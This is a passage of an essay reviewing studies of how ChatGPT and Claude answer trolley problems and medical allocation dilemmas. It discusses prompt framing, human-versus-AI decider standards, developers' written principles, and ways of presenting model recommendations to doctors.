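*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues, 2026) found no general utilitarian tendency in ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, contrary to a common assumption about AI. The models answered 12 dilemmas that earlier studies had put to 1,675 Iranian participants. Both models would divert a runaway trolley to save more people, but neither would push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Of the people who answered the footbridge case in Persian, 37% would have pushed him.

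The medical cases were more mixed. On a scale from 1 for "not at all moral" to 7 for "very moral", ChatGPT gave 1 and Claude gave 2 to taking organs from a comatose patient to save five others. ChatGPT gave 4 and Claude gave 5 to moving badly injured patients into intensive care when an elderly woman would lose her place there and die. Both actions sacrifice one person to save several, so counting lives can't explain the difference. The models seem to rate using someone's body as worse than giving that person's bed to someone else, as many people do.

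The form of the question mattered here as well. In one case, ChatGPT and Claude had to answer yes or no to whether a hospital director should take his own son off a ventilator to save five patients, and both endorsed it. In another, a director considered removing a young man from a ventilator to save five patients, and the models had to rate the action. ChatGPT gave it only 2 and Claude gave it 4. People's answers shifted in much the same way. Most accepted removing the son, but their most common rating for removing the young man was 1.

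Barabadi and colleagues appear to have recorded only one answer from each model to each question, so their results don't show how often a model would answer the same question differently. Newer versions often gave different answers from older ones, with ChatGPT-5 making the same choices as ChatGPT-4 in 82% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreeing with version 3.5 in 71%. Most of the cases were sacrificial dilemmas, which provide little evidence of whether a model would give up some total benefit to give people a fair chance.

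### A human decider or an AI?

None of these five experiments on kidneys, treasure and moral dilemmas compares what a model recommends for a human decision-maker with what it recommends for an AI, so they do not show whether models have learned anything like a value fork. Some experiments put the model in a human role, such as a hospital director, the head of a company or a pirate. Hosseini and colleagues told each model to answer as a participant in a study.

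This matters because the wording of a prompt may change which moral standard a model applies, even if nobody intends it to. A hospital might begin its instructions with "You are an experienced doctor" or with "You are an AI system that allocates treatment". If the model has learned different expectations of doctors and machines, it could treat B under the first prompt and toss a coin under the second. Researchers could test for this by giving a model the case of A and B twice, changing only who decides, and repeating the comparison with many wordings.

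Forced choices hide another possible answer, which is declining to choose. Barabadi and colleagues report that the models sometimes declined at first, replying that an AI lacks moral preferences and the capacity to decide directly. The researchers then asked them to pick one of the options. This made the answers easier to compare with people's, but it discarded the only replies that addressed whether an AI should be deciding.

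The lack of a comparison also affects what counts as misalignment. Hosseini and colleagues describe the models' preference for random allocation as a systematic normative misalignment, because most people would favour the patient with the healthier history. But the human data are about how people would allocate the kidney themselves, which is closest to the human-actor standard. If people want more fairness from AI than from humans, as Kneer and Viehoff found with scarce resources, a model that chooses at random might match what people want from AI better than one that copies their choices.

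That is only a possibility, because someone who wants a machine to ignore two extra years of life may still want it to consider a patient's drinking. Until researchers ask people who should get the kidney when an AI decides, we can't conclude from a model's low score for agreement with human choices that it differs from what people want it to do.

### What written principles can settle

Developers try to shape these answers partly through written principles, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. These principles settle the case of A and B only if they are specific enough. An instruction to be fair and to promote people's welfare could justify either tossing a coin or treating B. Unless developers also specify how much benefit a fair chance is worth, or instruct the model to leave such cases to a doctor, how the model makes the trade-off depends on what it learned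 in training.

The standard can depend on small differences in wording. A principle that requires a model to act like a good doctor uses the human-actor standard, while one that describes conduct suitable for an AI uses the AI-actor standard. Because each sounds reasonable, both could easily end up in the same document, and people might not notice that they conflict over A and B.

The preference for lotteries does not seem to come mainly from a company's own principles, since Hosseini and colleagues found it in several model families from different developers. They think training on human feedback probably contributes, because it penalises answers that could seem discriminatory, but they doubt it fully explains the preference. The models rated behaviour-based allocation as unfair, and extended reasoning did not weaken their preference for choosing at random.

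A doctor who consults a model may not notice any of this. Hosseini and colleagues warn that a model can agree with a doctor that a patient is responsible for an illness and then recommend a lottery the doctor did not expect. Dickerson and colleagues suggest showing users several defensible recommendations and how often the model gives each. For A and B, the doctor might see that the model recommended treating B in 88 runs out of 100 and tossing a coin in the other 12. These numbers measure how often the model gives each recommendation, but a doctor could easily mistake them for an 88% probability that treating B is right.

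Hubbard and colleagues suggest alerting users to the moral ambiguity and preventing the model from recommending an action. That would leave the decision to the doctor, provided she has time to make it. The model would also have to recognise which cases are ambiguous, but in the kidney study, models almost never chose "I need more information" when the researchers offered that option.
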